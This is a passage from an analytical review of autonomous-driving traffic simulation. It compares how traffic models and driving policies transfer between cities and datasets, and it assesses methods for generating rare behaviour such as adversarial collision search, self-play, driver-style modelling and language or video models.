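| Trained in | Tested in | Success rate | Realism score |
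|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 55.8% | 0.702 |
| Singapore | Boston | 36.7% | 0.659 |
| Singapore | Singapore | 55.5% | 0.701 |
| Boston | Singapore | 42.3% | 0.680 |

Training a policy in a different city lowered its success rate by 19 percentage points when tested in Boston and 13 when tested in Singapore. In Singapore, it also lowered the realism score by 0.022, about a ninth of the usable range. That range runs from 0.615, the score for vehicles that held their speed, to 0.806, the score for recorded human motion converted to the policy's set of actions.

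These policies were weak even in the cities they were trained on, where they failed to reach the goal in more than 40% of cases. Most of the Boston policy's failures in Singapore were also basic. The vehicle left the road and missed its goal in 36% of cases, ran out of time in 20%, and collided in only 4%. A policy with more training might lose less performance when moved from Boston to Singapore.

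The closest comparison for a dedicated traffic model is in *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Their model moves a human-driven car through an intersection, accounting for which other vehicles its driver could see. They trained one copy at an intersection called GL and another at one called MA, then tested both at GL. Both intersections are American and come from the INTERACTION dataset, so the country, driving side and labelling method were the same.

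The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the distribution of a quantity in simulated encounters with its distribution in real ones and is zero when the two match. The quantities describe the moments when a driver starts and stops adjusting speed for another vehicle.

| Model | Trained at | Time to collision, start | Relative speed, start | Length of adjustment | Time to collision, end | Relative speed, end |
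|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | GL | 0.044 | 0.053 | 0.423 | 0.057 | 0.214 |
| Hu and colleagues' model | GL | 0.013 | 0.031 | 0.254 | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| The same | MA | 0.032 | 0.043 | 0.313 | 0.047 | 0.124 |
| The same | MA, then one pass over GL data | 0.018 | 0.036 | 0.298 | 0.041 | 0.052 |

The copy trained at MA beat SMART on all five quantities, although SMART had been trained at the test site. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that their model generalises well. But they ran SMART with placeholder map inputs, so it drove without the real road layout, and their own model also receives the position where each car should end up. Comparing the two copies of their model is fairer. Moving from MA to GL raised the error by 23% to 340%, with the largest increase in the relative speed at the end of an encounter.

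One training pass over the GL data then recovered about three quarters of that loss for two of the quantities, but only about a quarter for the length of the adjustment and the final time to collision. So a model can lose accuracy between two intersections in one dataset and recover part of it with a little local data. The recordings at the two sites may differ in size, which could explain some of the difference between the copies.

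### Road layout, driving side and local custom

Traffic drives on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore. Wang and colleagues show the Boston policy steering two Singapore cars towards their right until they collide head-on, so this difference causes errors. They mirrored the Singapore scenes to find out how much of the loss the difference explains, since mirroring puts traffic on the right and changes nothing else.

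Mirroring the Singapore scenes raised the Boston policy's success rate only from 42.3% to 44.0%. In the reverse test, the Singapore policy rose from 36.7% to 38.2% on mirrored Boston scenes. Driving side accounts for roughly a tenth of the success lost in the new city, and with 800 test scenes a change that small could be chance. Realism fell slightly in Singapore and by 0.031 in Boston, which is hard to explain if driving side was the main problem.

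Road layout seems to matter much more. Wang and colleagues took the Boston policy and trained it further by self-play on Singapore maps, without recorded Singapore paths. It then reached 87–94% success and a realism score of 0.757–0.770, well above the policy cloned from Singapore drivers. Extra training alone does not explain the gain, because the same self-play on Boston scenes helped much less in Singapore. A policy trained with both self-play and the 3,200 recorded Singapore scenes did only modestly better than the one trained without those recordings.

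Every version of the policy receives the local map as an input while it drives. The Boston policy still left the road in Singapore, apparently because it had never been trained on lanes of that shape. Loading a new city's map into a model trained elsewhere may therefore not be enough to simulate traffic there.

Local custom may matter more than these results suggest. The realism score depends heavily on collisions and road departures, which practice on the right map can correct. Nine seconds is too short to show much local custom, and Wang and colleagues point out that the score does not directly assess signalling, horn use or courtesy gestures. The Singapore training and test scenes also all come from one district and share its road network. The scene generator used for self-play took its traffic densities and speeds from the recordings, so the method had some information about local traffic.

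Datasets also differ in ways that have nothing to do with driving. One may map a parking bay as part of the road while another draws the road edge in front of it, so a model that parks correctly appears to leave the road in the second. Scoring rules can also make normal driving look wrong. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro and colleagues converted drone recordings from four German cities and San Francisco into nuPlan's format. Under nuPlan's usual limits, the recorded human drivers scored only about 65 out of 100 in the new scenes. With looser limits, which for instance allowed a car to stray 3 metres from the drivable area instead of 0.3, the same drives scored about 90.

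### Unfamiliar scenes or harder ones

Canevaro and colleagues tested driving algorithms, not traffic models. Four of the five algorithms were trained on nuPlan. The fifth, PDM-Closed, uses rules instead, so its results give a rough idea of how much harder the new scenes are. The table compares scores on nuPlan's Val14 scenes with scores in the five new cities.

| Program | Replayed traffic: nuPlan | New cities | Change | IDM traffic: nuPlan | New cities | Change |
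|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 93 | 48 | −45 | 92 | 50 | −42 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 84 | 34 | −50 | 77 | 49 | −28 |
| PLUTO (imitation with rules) | 93 | 37 | −56 | 92 | 63 | −29 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 90 | 37 | −52 | 83 | 49 | −33 |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 94 | 73 | −21 | 93 | 70 | −23 |

The imitation programs lost more than half their scores in replayed traffic, which Canevaro and colleagues regard as a failure to generalise. But the rule-based program, which had not learned from any recording, lost only 6 to 11 points less, and in IDM traffic it lost more than the imitation programs did. Training on nuPlan therefore cannot explain most of the overall drop.

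The average hides large differences between cities. Sindelfingen supplies 490 of the 1,182 scenes, and PDM-Closed scored only 27 there, against 49 for Diffusion Planner. In Munich, PDM-Closed scored 57 and Diffusion Planner 22. San Francisco is a better test of how planners handle an unfamiliar city, because the rule-based PDM-Closed did fairly well there. In replayed traffic, PDM-Closed lost 15 points compared with nuPlan, while PLUTO lost 33, PlanTF 44 and Diffusion Planner 53. This is evidence that planners trained by imitation transfer poorly to new cities, even to an American one. However, the result depends on the traffic, since only Diffusion Planner lost clearly more than PDM-Closed among IDM vehicles.

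CaRL was also trained on nuPlan, but its score fell far less than the others', so training on one dataset does not always cause a large drop. It learned from rewards for progress, safety and comfort, which mean the same thing in every city and closely match the benchmark's scoring. A traffic model cannot rely fully on such rewards, because it has to reproduce how people in a given place drive, whether or not they drive well.

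The results for a traffic model in *Transferring Causal Driving Patterns for Generalizable Traffic Simulation with Diffusion-Based Distillation* are hard to interpret for the same reason. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained the diffusion model VBD on part of the Waymo data and ran it in unseen Waymo scenes and in 498 scenes from INTERACTION, where vehicles are close together and often interact. The tested car repeated its recorded path while the model moved the others.

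| Error rate | VBD, Waymo | VBD, INTERACTION | Adapted model, Waymo | Adapted model, INTERACTION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 10.4% | 12.4% | 7.6% | 6.9% |
| Off the road | 5.9% | 7.1% | 5.4% | 3.1% |
| Wrong way | 2.6% | 7.3% | 2.2% | 5.9% |

VBD's collisions rose by a fifth in the new dataset, but denser traffic could have caused this even if the model transferred well. Its wrong-way driving nearly tripled, which density is less likely to explain. Unfamiliar road layouts or differences in how the two datasets' maps mark lane direction could be responsible. A model trained on INTERACTION would help decide between these explanations, but Chen and colleagues did not include one.

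The adapted model is a second network that first learns to reproduce VBD's internal features and action probabilities. It then trains on artificial scenes generated by VBD and steered towards a small number of real INTERACTION paths and away from collisions. Its lower error rates are not zero-shot results, because it uses samples from the target dataset, but they suggest that a few local recordings can correct many collisions and road departures. Wrong-way driving fell least and remained well above the Waymo rate.

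Chen and colleagues also compared traffic models on OnSite, a test platform that supplies a map and a short stretch of motion and allows no fine-tuning. The adapted model scored 63 out of 100 in total, VBD 61, SMART 52 and the IDM 34. SMART had been more accurate than VBD on the Waymo data, where its best path was 0.78 metres from the recording on average, against 1.20 for VBD. On OnSite, SMART's motion matched the recorded distribution better than VBD's, and it lost points mainly on safety and on how effectively its traffic tested the driving software, so its lower total does not necessarily mean that it transfers worse.

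### When training elsewhere gives better results

In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) found several cases where models trained on one dataset did better on a second dataset than models trained on the second. This suggests that a dataset can teach a model about more than its own roads. They trained driving algorithms by reinforcement learning on either 5,000 Waymo scenes or 5,000 Boston scenes from nuPlan, then tested each on 1,000 scenes from both. They used five algorithms, each with and without an added network that predicts how soon the car will collide or leave the road. The table gives the average success rate of the ten versions.

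| | Tested on Waymo | Tested on nuPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Waymo | 85% | 68% |
| Trained on nuPlan | 72% | 75% |

On average, then, training on a dataset's own scenes gave the best results on that dataset. But three of the ten Waymo-trained versions reached the destination in nuPlan more often than their nuPlan-trained counterparts, and a fourth tied. The best of them, an algorithm called CPO with the added predictor, succeeded in 83% of nuPlan scenes after Waymo training and 78% after nuPlan training. Eight of the ten Waymo-trained versions also left the road less often in nuPlan than their counterparts did.

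There was also an exception in the other direction. The algorithm OnCRPO succeeded in 90% of Waymo scenes after training on nuPlan, compared with 82% after training on Waymo, but it also incurred almost three times the penalty for collisions and road departures. The results are uneven enough that some of the wins in either direction may be due to chance variation in training. The study's significance tests compare versions with and without the predictor, so they do not show which dataset is better to train on.

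The penalty for moving from Waymo to nuPlan is smaller than for the reverse, which Keswani and Bhattacharyya attribute to the greater diversity of the Waymo data. They cite its 85 vehicles per scene, against 52 in nuPlan, and its longer routes and more numerous intersections. These figures describe how busy the scenes are, which is not quite the same as how varied they are, and the nuPlan scenes have almost twice as many pedestrians. Waymo's data also cover six cities instead of one and come from a deliberate search for interactions. Any of these differences could have produced the smaller penalty.

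The finding applies only partly to traffic models. A reward-based algorithm takes roads, routes and starting positions from the log but learns to drive from the rewards, so busy scenes from another city can be good practice. A traffic model trained by imitation also copies the driving in the log, so it would learn the other city's driving habits too.

### More recordings from the same source

A developer can also record more data in the same place instead of recording in new ones. In *On Learning Closed-Loop Probabilistic Multi-Agent Simulator*, Lu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained their traffic model, NIVA, on different fractions of Waymo's 487,000 training scenes and tested it on other Waymo scenes.

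| Share of training data | Approximate number of scenes | Realism score | Closest rollout's distance from recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,900 | 0.6285 | 1.89 m |
| 10% | 49,000 | 0.7028 | 1.69 m |
| 20% | 97,000 | 0.7412 | 1.61 m |
| 100% | 487,000 | 0.7594 | 1.41 m |

Each doubling of the training data added about 0.026 to the realism score from 1% to 20% of the dataset, and about 0.008 from 20% to 100%. The second gain may be even smaller than that, because Lu and colleagues elsewhere report a score of 0.7543 for the model trained on all the data. The distance from the recording fell at a steadier rate, so the model was still learning something that the realism score barely reflects.

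The last fivefold increase in scenes gained 0.018, close to the 0.022 that Wang and colleagues' policy lost when it moved from Boston to Singapore. The comparison is rough because the models and test scenes differ, but it suggests that one change of city loses about as much performance as several hundred thousand extra scenes add.

Driving policies can level off sooner. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a policy trained by behaviour cloning on Waymo data improved little beyond about 20,000 scenes, or 50 hours of driving. The researchers had removed all scenes with traffic lights or overpasses, leaving about 90,000 of more than 400,000, so the data were less varied than the full set.

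Jeon and colleagues also examined what the network had learned from the extra scenes by training simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict the future positions of nearby vehicles from its internal activity. The probes' overall accuracy, relative to probes on the raw input, stopped rising at around 10,000 scenes. More data from the same source improved predictions mainly for common behaviour, such as going straight on, and much less for turning or reversing. Before near-collisions, the networks often failed to register the dangerous vehicle in time.

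Performance can keep improving well beyond the 50 hours of data at which Jeon and colleagues found a plateau. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Waymo researchers Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by the company's safety drivers, about 350 times as much as nuPlan contains. Performance kept improving with computing power according to a power law, in which every tenfold increase brings a similar proportional gain. Results in closed-loop simulation also improved. To make the best use of additional computing power, they had to enlarge the network one and a half times as fast as the dataset. A network that stays the same size while its dataset grows will therefore stop improving earlier, which may partly explain the plateau at 50 hours.

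An event that happens once in 100,000 hours would appear an average of 4.5 times in a 450,000-hour log, compared with 0.013 times in nuPlan's 1,300 hours. But the recordings in the larger log come from cities such as San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, so recording more hours there would not capture driving customs found only elsewhere.

All three studies tested their models on data from the training source, so their results don't show how additional scenes affect performance in other cities. Performance that levels off on the training source may still be improving elsewhere, if the model learns things from the additional scenes that are useful there, or it may have levelled off there much earlier.

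### One source against several

*Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (Jaiswal, 2026) comes closest to comparing variety with volume directly. It studies a learned representation, in which a network summarises the first 30 steps of a scene and predicts its own summary of the next 20. The squared error of that prediction is the "surprise score", and a lower score on unfamiliar scenes is meant to indicate better generalisation. Jaiswal tested every version on 24,988 scenes from Argoverse 2.

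| Training data | Number of scenes | Surprise score | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 63,000 | 0.273 | 3 |
| nuPlan and Argoverse 2 | 63,000 | 0.228 | 3 |
| Argoverse 2 | 200,000 | 0.264 | 1 |
| nuPlan and Argoverse 2 | 263,000 | 0.236 | 3 |

With the same amount of training data, the mixture reduced surprise by 16.5%. Jaiswal concludes that geographic variety predicts generalisation better than the amount of data does. However, the mixture was sampled at random from 63,000 nuPlan scenes and 200,000 Argoverse 2 scenes, so about three quarters of it, some 48,000 scenes, came from the same dataset as the test scenes. The first two rows therefore mostly compare training on a different dataset with training on the test dataset, which would be expected to give better results.

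The comparison with Argoverse 2 alone does not have this flaw. There the mixture did better with less than a third as many scenes, even though the larger set was entirely local. But this result comes from a single training run that became unstable, as Jaiswal acknowledges. The surprise score is also a doubtful way to compare networks, because each network's error is measured in that network's own internal units. A network that produces similar summaries for all scenes can have a low score without predicting traffic any better.

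None of the studies has all the controls needed to measure the effect of relying on one source.

| Study | What it tests | Comparison trained at the test site | Equal training volume | One source against several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Driving policy that moves all vehicles | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hu and colleagues | Traffic model | Yes | Not stated | No |
| Canevaro and colleagues | Driving algorithms | No, but a rule-based program | No | No |
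| Chen and colleagues | Traffic model | No | No | No |
| Keswani and Bhattacharyya | Driving algorithms | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jaiswal | Learned representation | One unstable run | Yes, in the main comparison | Yes, but the mixture includes the test source |

A suitable experiment needs three sources, A, B and C, and a traffic model whose design stays the same throughout:

1. Convert all three sources to one format, with the same map features, time step and types of road user, and select scenes with a similar mix of manoeuvres and traffic density.
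2. Train one model on a fixed number of scenes from A, a second on the same number from B, and a third on half from each.
3. Run all three in scenes from C, which none of them has seen. Run them in held-out scenes from A and B too, because the mixed model has only half as many examples of each place's habits and may do worse there.
4. Train a fourth model on the same number of scenes from C, to show how well a local model does.
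5. Repeat every training run several times, then exchange the roles of the sources so that each serves as the test.

Suppose the models trained on A and B score 0.68 and 0.70 in C, the mixed model 0.71, and the local one 0.73. The mixed model then scores 0.02 higher than the average of the two single-source models, but only 0.01 higher than the better one. It is still 0.02 below the local model, a gap that only local data has closed. If the mixed model had scored 0.70, the developer would have done just as well by training on B alone. Five runs of each model should be enough to detect differences of this size, if the scores vary as little as those of Wang and colleagues' adapted policies, whose realism scores typically differed by about 0.003 between runs.

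Much of this is possible with existing data. Wang and colleagues trained their Boston and Singapore policies on 3,200 scenes each. Training a policy on 1,600 scenes from Boston and 1,600 from Pittsburgh, then testing it in Singapore, would show whether a second city helps when the labelling stays the same. Repeating the experiment with Waymo, Argoverse 2 and nuPlan as the three sources would add the differences in labelling and selection between datasets. Comparing the two results would indicate how much of the single-dataset limit comes from the places and how much from the way each organisation records them.

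Collisions and road departures dominate the realism score, so the experimenters should also count how often each model produces behaviours that are common in C and rare in A, such as motorcycles passing between lanes. They could then run driving programs with known faults in each model's traffic and record which faults appear. A mixed model might expose more faults even if its realism score is no higher.

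## Attempts to generate behaviour that the log lacks

Recording in more cities is slow, and *HiD²* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that reusing or perturbing an existing dataset cannot make up for critical cases that are almost absent from it. Some researchers have therefore sought variety through searches for collisions, hand-designed driving styles, self-play, and models trained on text or video. Others still use the log but move its rarest behaviour to new places.

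Behaviour that differs from the log is easy to generate, but it is useful for testing only if it also occurs on real roads. A simulated car that slides sideways across a dry junction, for example, differs from every log but does not help a tester evaluate driving software. The realism score cannot establish whether the added behaviour occurs on real roads.

### Moving rare behaviour to new scenes

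Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *ECoSim*, take rare behaviour from one recorded scene and have a simulated driver repeat it in another. They start from an existing traffic model such as SMART, leave its parameters unchanged, and add a small network that steers it by scaling and shifting its internal signals:

new signal = γ × old signal + β

Before training, γ is close to 1 and β is close to 0, so the steered model drives like the original. The small network then learns which values produce a requested behaviour. A user can request a behaviour with a sketched path, a sentence or a behaviour code, which is a list of numbers that another network computes from a recorded driver's motion and surroundings.

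To generate rare behaviour, Chen and colleagues followed four steps:

1. They found the 0.1% of scenes in the Waymo data that a version of SMART predicted worst.
2. They picked out eight kinds of behaviour from these scenes, including aggressive U-turns, tight merges, weaving across several lanes and threading between stopped cars.
3. For each kind, they retrieved the 30 road users elsewhere in the data whose surroundings best matched the original driver's.
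4. They gave these road users the original driver's behaviour code and let the traffic model drive everyone else as usual.

The steered drivers' paths differed by 11.3 metres on average from those the unmodified model produced, so the codes had a large effect. Choosing which road users received the codes by matching their surroundings, rather than at random, cut the collision rate from 0.318 to 0.157 and the off-road rate from 0.155 to 0.066.

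Even the lower collision rate is far too high for ordinary traffic. Chen and colleagues attribute many of the collisions to the conflict between completing the manoeuvre and avoiding other vehicles. They give no rate for the unmodified model in the same scenes. In a separate test with common manoeuvres such as turning and braking, behaviour codes raised the collision rate from 0.056 to 0.077. Steering the model therefore causes some collisions itself, but the rare manoeuvres probably cause most of them.

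This method probably adds behaviour that occurs on real roads, because each manoeuvre comes from a recording. Scenes that are hard to predict may also include tracking errors, but sorting the scenes into recognisable manoeuvres should remove most of these. It is less certain that the behaviour would occur in the new place, since drivers may make U-turns at one junction but not at another of the same shape. The method also cannot transfer behaviour that was never recorded.

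### Searching for collisions

Adversarial methods search for movements of the other road users that make the tested car fail. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation*, a paper on generating camera views of traffic, calls them the dominant approach in 2026. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) presented an influential early example, STRIVE. It uses a traffic model trained on nuScenes, a dataset of 20-second clips.

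The traffic model represents each vehicle's future by a vector *z*, from which it can calculate a path. It also estimates how probable each vector is, given the map and the previous two seconds. STRIVE starts from a recorded scene and repeatedly adjusts the vectors to bring some vehicle closer to the tested car. Penalties discourage collisions between the other vehicles, large departures from the recording, and improbable behaviour. For vehicle *i*, the penalty for improbable behaviour is proportional to

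−γᵢ ln p(zᵢ)

The weight γᵢ is close to 1 for most vehicles but falls towards 0 for whichever is about to hit the tested car. Rempe and colleagues needed this exception because the training data contained no collisions, and a strong penalty made collisions difficult to cause. The background traffic therefore stays close to the learned distribution, while the colliding vehicle can depart from it. That vehicle must still follow a simple model of steering and acceleration.

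STRIVE then runs a second search for a path that would have let the tested car escape. If it finds none, it discards the scene, because testers learn nothing about the car's software when the car is boxed in from all sides. With a rule-based driving program, collisions rose from 1.2% of the original scenes to 27.4% of the altered ones, and the second search found an escape in 86.8% of these collisions. The search uses the attacker's whole movement, including the part still to come, so an escape path does not mean that an attentive human would have avoided the crash.

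STRIVE did expose a real fault in the program, which could not change lanes and so could not escape the many collisions that were head-on or from behind. The learned traffic model also made the attacks less erratic. When the tested car followed replayed paths, attackers accelerated at 0.98 m/s² on average, compared with 2.00 m/s² for a method that optimised one car's acceleration without a learned model.

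Neither result shows that real drivers behave like the attackers. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* that real drivers do not set out to hit anyone, and that adversarial methods neglect near misses. Their alternative, developed at the self-driving company Waabi, learns from examples of dangerous driving instead of searching for it. They found about 500 clips of abrupt cut-ins, hard braking and similar events in the company's logs, and added about 10,000 simulated clips in which one car follows a script to cut in or brake hard.

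One network learns to represent both ordinary and dangerous driving as vectors. A second learns to move a vector from the ordinary region to the dangerous one, and moving it only partway gives a milder scene. Gong and colleagues tested the result on the 20% of real dangerous clips that they had kept out of training. They counted a near miss when the time to collision with the vehicle ahead fell below three seconds.

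| Method | Near misses | Simulated vehicles colliding | Average distance from recorded paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic model without steering | 22.9% | 0.7% | 5.71 m |
| Same model, trained only on dangerous clips | 31.2% | 0.8% | 7.32 m |
| STRIVE | 30.2% | 7.0% | 7.22 m |
| Flow-VAE | 45.8% | 1.6% | 6.51 m |

Flow-VAE produced more near misses than STRIVE with less than a quarter of the collisions. However, the test used only about 100 clips, and the difference in near misses is about 15 clips. The comparison also favours Flow-VAE, which learned from clips like those in the test, whereas Rempe and colleagues designed STRIVE to cause crashes. Comparing generated danger with real danger is still the right kind of test, and most adversarial methods are not tested this way.

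In a separate experiment, training the second network gave 35% near misses with only real dangerous clips, 40% with only simulated clips, and 58% with mixtures containing 40% or 60% real clips. The scripted cut-ins therefore helped the model reproduce real ones. But they do not widen the range of dangers much, because the scripts contain only two manoeuvres and the real clips contain only what the company's engineers searched for.

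*CCFM* (2026) generates dangerous traffic by assigning one vehicle to cause a chosen type of collision while the others react. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) changes the starting scene instead of the drivers' behaviour. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes a persistent trade-off in this research, in which pursuing danger alone can make traffic unrealistic and strictly requiring realism makes it less dangerous.

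### Driving styles designed by hand

A developer can also decide in advance what kinds of driver the traffic should contain. Yang and colleagues do this with rules for single manoeuvres. They divide the lanes of real maps into four-metre cells and insert extra vehicles that turn, change lane and overtake. A vehicle changes lane only if the cell beside it and the cells directly in front of and behind that one are free, so it needs about 12 metres of clear road. This rule excludes the tight cut-ins that a tester would most like to see. Their absence matters less for training prediction models, which was the main purpose of the data.

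*Diverse Human Driving Vehicle Simulation in Background Traffic for Autonomous Driving Tests* (Li, Wu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents HDSim, which models drivers' styles. Each background car runs a competent driving program, and HDSim distorts what that program perceives. For an aggressive driver, the car ahead appears further away than it is, so the simulated car follows too closely. For a drunk driver, straight lane markings appear curved. A language model turns a description of the driver into code that applies these distortions. Personality stays fixed during a run, fatigue or drunkenness changes periodically, and lapses of attention occur at random.

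Li and colleagues tested a driving program called InterFuser on ten routes in the CARLA simulator, among 30 cars that all had the same driving style. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other infractions. To check realism, they had five people sort 3,901 recorded paths from the INTERACTION dataset into four styles, then tested whether classifiers trained on those labels could recognise the simulated styles. An F1 score of 100% means perfect recognition.

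| Style of the traffic | Change in InterFuser's driving score | Recognition of the style (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | −54.5% | 97.8% |
| Drunk | −52.3% | not tested |
| Fatigued | −38.1% | 72.7% |
| Distracted | −35.4% | 45.0% |
| Cautious | −21.9% | 98.1% |

Li and colleagues state that HDSim reveals up to 68% more failures. The figure seems to come from another driving program, AIM, whose driving score fell by 67.6% in aggressive traffic. The driving score does not count failures. The traffic also had 30 aggressive drivers on the same roads, which would be unusual anywhere. When Li and colleagues mixed three driving styles, AIM's score fell by only 24.5%.

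Drunk, tired and distracted people drive on real roads, so HDSim clearly aims at behaviour that logs lack. It is much less clear whether HDSim reproduces that behaviour. The labels record what five people inferred from a car's path, and nobody can reliably tell from a path that its driver was tired. The classifiers recognised distracted driving poorly, and Li and colleagues had no recordings of drunk drivers for comparison. They matched three simulated crashes to cases in a US government database, which shows that such crashes happen but not that people get into them the way the simulated drivers did. The aggressive and cautious styles have better support, but a large dataset probably contains both already.

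### Self-play with and without human driving

Drivers trained by self-play meet many situations that no recording contains, because they start by driving at random and improve gradually. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) gave each simulated driver 1 point for reaching its destination and subtracted 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. The drivers had no human driving to copy, but their maps, starting positions and destinations came from Waymo logs, so the method kept the log's places and mix of journeys.

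In 10,000 unseen scenes, 99.8% of the simulated drivers reached their destination, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. These figures measure reliability but not how closely the driving resembles that of people. A reward based only on reaching destinations and avoiding collisions allows much behaviour that human drivers would not show.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human driving it takes to correct this. They trained a small model by behaviour cloning on 30 minutes of Waymo driving and then froze it. Next they trained a new policy by self-play, adding a penalty to the usual training loss:

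penalty = λ × KL(clone ‖ policy)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, which is the forward KL divergence with the clone in place of the data. The penalty applies in the situations that the policy reaches, including many that are absent from the 30 minutes of driving. Self-play supplied another 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving.

| Simulated driver | Human driving used | Realism score | At-fault collisions among replayed traffic |
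|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 0.680 | 2.1% |
| Self-play with a clone | 30 minutes | 0.725 | 0.7% |
| SMART, fine-tuned | 52 days | 0.755 | 1.6% |

Without human data, the policy drove much too fast and squeezed through narrow gaps. It completed a scene in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 with the clone. Its average distance along the road from the recorded driver's position was 13.3 metres, compared with 5.6 with the clone. Much of the behaviour that pure self-play added therefore differed from the log only because it was unlike human driving. GIGAFLOW, another 2025 self-play system without human data, produced more natural driving, but Cornelisse and colleagues note that it needed nine separately tuned reward terms.

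Using more than 30 minutes of human driving did not raise the realism score further, and SMART still scored higher. The figure of 52 days for SMART counts overlapping scenes in full. The scores can be compared only within this study, because Chen and colleagues report 0.773 for a fine-tuned SMART of the same type.

SMART was more realistic than the policy trained with a clone but caused more than twice as many collisions. Both crash more often than people do. The policy caused a collision in 0.7% of nine-second scenes, or about once every 21 minutes of driving, and SMART in 1.6%, or about once every nine minutes. Some of these collisions happened because the replayed vehicles could not react. In the 200 most difficult interactive scenes, the rate for self-play with human data rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

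Thirty minutes of driving has only a 0.5% chance of containing an event that happens once in 100 hours. The human data therefore corrected everyday habits such as speed and following distance, while the policy's behaviour in rare situations still comes mostly from self-play. Cornelisse and colleagues did not compare that behaviour with what human drivers do. Self-play more plausibly adds competent behaviour than human behaviour. Competence is useful when the tested car does something unexpected and the traffic has to respond sensibly, and it probably also explains why self-play on local maps helped policies adapt to a new city. But there is no reason to expect self-play to produce the particular mistakes that people make.

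### Language models

Language models contain a lot of written knowledge about what people do near roads. *Adversarial and Reactive Traffic Entities for Behavior-Realistic Driving Simulation* (Ransiek, Reis and colleagues, 2024) notes that a developer can describe the desired behaviour in words instead of designing a mathematical objective. It also warns that these models make things up and are often too slow to control a vehicle directly.

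In *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) control simulated people with a language model that also accepts images. They wrote instructions for more than 50 types of situation, such as people retrieving objects, moving traffic cones or getting into cars, and placed these situations in over 230 nuPlan scenes. Every two seconds, the model receives a person's instructions, a description and picture of the surroundings, and the result of the last action. It then chooses a direction, a speed and sometimes an action such as picking something up. A separate network turns the choice into a smooth path. In ten types of situation that a program could check, the simulated people behaved as intended 89% of the time.

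The scenes were difficult for established driving programs. On a safety score from 0 to 1, PDM-Hybrid did best with 0.774, while the IDM program scored 0.507 and Diffusion Planner 0.425. In this part of the benchmark, the simulated people repeated movements that the language model had generated beforehand, because running it live took about ten times as long. A person who would have stopped for the tested car may therefore walk into its path, as in log replay. The simulated people also moved at 2.04 m/s on average, about twice the 0.97 m/s in the nuPlan recordings and faster than most people walk. This gives a driving program less time to respond, although people with an errand do hurry, and the recordings may include some people who were standing still.

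People do move cones and load parcels beside roads, so many of these situations happen in real traffic even where nuPlan lacks them. But Gu and colleagues thought of each one, and the language model filled in how it unfolds. Any situation they did not think of would still be missing.

*REARL* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to bring simulated motorway traffic back towards a recording rather than to add variety. When speeds or spacing drift too far from the data, the language model selects a real vehicle in a similar position and adjusts the simulated driver to act like that vehicle.

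### Video models

The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) announced in February, learned partly from videos unrelated to driving. It adapts Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a large and varied collection of videos and generates interactive 3D scenes. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images, so engineers can test both how the software perceives the road and how it drives. They can control a simulation by setting the tested car's actions, by changing the road layout and the behaviour of other road users, or by writing instructions.

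Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, an elephant, and a broken-down lorry facing the wrong way. The company says the video training lets it explore situations its fleet has never encountered. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations, so there are no figures for how often the generated traffic behaves plausibly.

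Most of the examples add unusual weather, objects and scenery. These are useful for testing perception, but a convincing picture of snow on a street of palm trees does not show how drivers there would brake. The model may have learned something about how people brake in snow from videos of them driving in it, and Waymo could test this by comparing the generated drivers with recorded ones. The function that turns ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation has the strongest link to real roads, because the events in the footage happened.

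### Why generated danger gives no crash rate

A single generated scene can reveal a fault. If the movements are physically possible, a real driver might plausibly make them and the tested car could have avoided the crash, then the software has a weakness, however rare the scene is. A crash rate also depends on how often each kind of scene occurs:

crash rate = Σ p(x) c(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × c(x)

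Here x is a kind of scene, p(x) its share of real driving, q(x) its share of the test, and c(x) the probability that the tested car crashes in it. The ratio p(x)/q(x), called the importance weight, reduces the influence of scenes that the generator produces more often than they occur in real driving.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 generated scenes, of which 500 contain a sharp cut-in and the rest are ordinary. The tested car crashes in 100 of the cut-in scenes and in none of the ordinary ones. The raw crash rate is 10%, but the estimate for real roads depends on how common such cut-ins are there.

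| Real share of scenes with such a cut-in | Weight of each generated cut-in | Estimated crash rate per scene |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00002 | 1 in 500,000 |

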